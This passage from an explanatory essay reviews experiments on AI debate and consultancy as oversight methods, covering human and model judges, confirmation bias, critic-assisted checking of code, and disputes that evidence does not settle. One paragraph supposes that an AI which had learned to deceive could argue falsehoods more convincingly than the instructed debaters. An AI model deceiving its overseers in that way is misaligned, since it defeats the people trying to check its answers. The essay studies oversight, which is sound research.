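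For a second experiment, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each judged 48 answers from GPT-4 over several weeks. They spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, without AI, and knew that the answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a separate list of questions to look into for each answer, written by GPT-4. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), describes this experiment in more detail.

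The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list of suggested questions and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After sixteen hours of research each, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. The lists may have been too weak to help. For the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

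On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports an existing belief.

A fruitless search can be a good reason for a little more confidence, so it is worth working out how much. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and never for right ones. Someone who finds none should then put the chance that the answer is right at

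0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.81

This person is right to become more confident, even if the answer is wrong. But for the other 30% of wrong answers, people find a contradiction, and their confidence should drop to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57% (0.70 × 0.81). In the experiment it rose, so the participants must have read too much into finding nothing, found misleading material, or started with less confidence in GPT-4 than its record justified.

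Neither experiment tested a multi-turn debate, so neither refutes the earlier debate results. They do set a harder standard for a procedure to meet. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any such procedure than with open consultancy by a leading model.

### A debate with human judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested multi-turn debates on people who held mistaken beliefs. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

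One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks none ever flew will probably believe that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market. In each group, about half the participants started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. Each participant chose between two statements, went through one procedure and then chose again, except that one debate group made its second choice between a different pair of statements on the same topic. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater spoke three times, in at most 100 words, and had to defend its assigned statement. In consultancy, the same model argued for one statement while the judge asked it questions.

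| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then questions about a related statement | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, later followed by group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |

The 16-point rise in the main debate group was statistically significant. Consultancy made no significant difference. But the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, and more than half of its improvement only brought it back to 50%. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 people. If they had all guessed, they would have matched or beaten the group's final score of 57.6% about one time in eleven.

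The group in the last row, which read the same kind of debates, gained 11 points, but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The two groups' combined accuracy rose from about 47% to about 61%, which would be hard to explain by luck. Debate probably helped these people, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

It is less certain that debate beat consultancy, because the two groups were only 9 points apart after the procedures, a difference that chance could easily produce with groups of this size. The procedures also differed in more than the number of speakers. Judges could question the consultant but could only read the debate.

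Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related statements. The third row is consistent with this, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the 95% margin of error runs from 49% to 67%. Participants may have learned something general about supersonic aircraft or may have been guessing.

People's confidence after a debate helped indicate whether their judgment was right. Across the main debate group and the discussion group, 61% of all judgments were right, but 74% were right when people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 hardly improved accuracy and left only 28% of the judgments. An organisation could use such a threshold to decide which answers to send to an expert.

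When the researchers grouped individual judgments and took the majority as the decision, accuracy also rose from 43% before the debates to 63% after them. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 46% and 65%. The accuracies after the debates are close to what we would expect from three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time, whose majority would be right about 66% of the time. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%.

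An overseer who could trust an AI would do better to ask it directly than to judge a debate. Several of the weaker models in the same study chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people chose it 58% of the time after reading one. This isn't a fair comparison of knowledge, because half of the human participants started with a false belief, but it shows how often people were still wrong after a debate. The argument for using debate applies when nobody can assume that the AI is honest. Even then, the experiment may overstate how well debate works, because Claude argued for false statements only when instructed to. A system that had learned to deceive people might argue for them much more convincingly.

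### When the judge is a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers training a model through debate will be tempted to use another model as the judge. Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with model judges in two setups. In the first, the judges simply answered the questions. In the second, the researchers told half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one, to imitate the mix among the human participants. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate for the larger commercial models.

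| Model judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 52.3% to 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% to 90.4% | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.8% | 53.8% to 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1% |

Three of these ten changes were statistically significant, all improvements: GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with an assigned belief. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgments is therefore too broad. Small open models did worse. For example, Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48% without an assigned belief, roughly chance level.

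The assigned beliefs also may not represent human beliefs well. When its instructions gave it a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. It may have been obeying those instructions, which a person with a false belief would not have.

Discussion among model judges often led them to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy, but discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

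Elasky and colleagues studied a different kind of debate, also using only models as judges. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree, so neither side had to defend an answer it would not have given. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The study compared this debate with open consultancy, which had no critic.

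The critic helped in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those three, the judge's score rose by about 14 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful kind of improvement for a developer who trains a model on such verdicts.

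Pairings benefited only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, when a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program on that input. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, judges tended to report the critic's disagreement as one more opinion. This explanation is plausible but not well established, because there were only five pairings.

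Letting the two sides reply to each other produced no measurable additional benefit. One independent critique produced most of the benefit and takes less work than a debate. If the same were true of human judges, a chatbot that showed one well-chosen objection beside its answer might help users as much as a long exchange. These studies did not test this on people.

### Disputes that evidence does not settle

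Each of these experiments had an answer key, which recorded facts such as whether an animal lived in Scotland or whether a program passed its tests. A judge could get these wrong, but a more careful judge would have been right. Elasky and colleagues got the strongest results, in programming and logic, and they say nobody has yet tested whether the same mechanism works in fields where no program can check the answer.

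Debate helps by breaking a large question into smaller ones until the judge reaches one she can settle. It may not work as well in many fields, because some of the smaller questions are still matters of judgment on which experts disagree. For example, the reviewers of the AI-written research papers thought the choice of data was unprincipled. If an AI debater had defended that choice as standard practice and its opponent had attacked it, the judge would have faced the same question that divides reviewers, with a skilled advocate on each side.

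Even a little disagreement over the parts can produce a lot over the whole. Suppose a paper deserves acceptance only if it passes five such judgments, and that for each of them 90% of experts would pass it. If an expert's five opinions are independent, the chance that she accepts the paper is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Two experts would then reach opposite verdicts about 48% of the time (2 × 0.59 × 0.41), even though nine in ten experts agree on each part. Real experts would probably agree more often, because opinions on related matters are rarely independent, but breaking the question up would not remove their disagreement.

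Fact-checking has the same difficulty. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI called the claim false, with 31% certainty. According to the evidence, the claim came from a distorted quotation. In the original, a badly placed windmill may never generate the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader who verifies all of this must still decide whether the claim is false, or true of some windmills and misleading about the rest.

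Defenders of debate can reply that experts often disagree because they have noticed different things, and a debate can put all of those things before the judge. An opponent might also turn a matter of taste into a factual claim. Instead of saying "the data are badly chosen", the opponent could say "the result disappears when you add the years you left out", which the judge can have somebody test. How much of a typical dispute can be converted this way is an open question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between fields such as statistics and the law of evidence.

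A single verdict on the disputes that remain would hide the fact the overseer most needs to know, that competent people would disagree. Several experts could judge the debate separately and report how they split, which costs more but avoids overstating their certainty. But if most experts share a mistake, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the panel's votes would not reveal it, even if they were unanimous.
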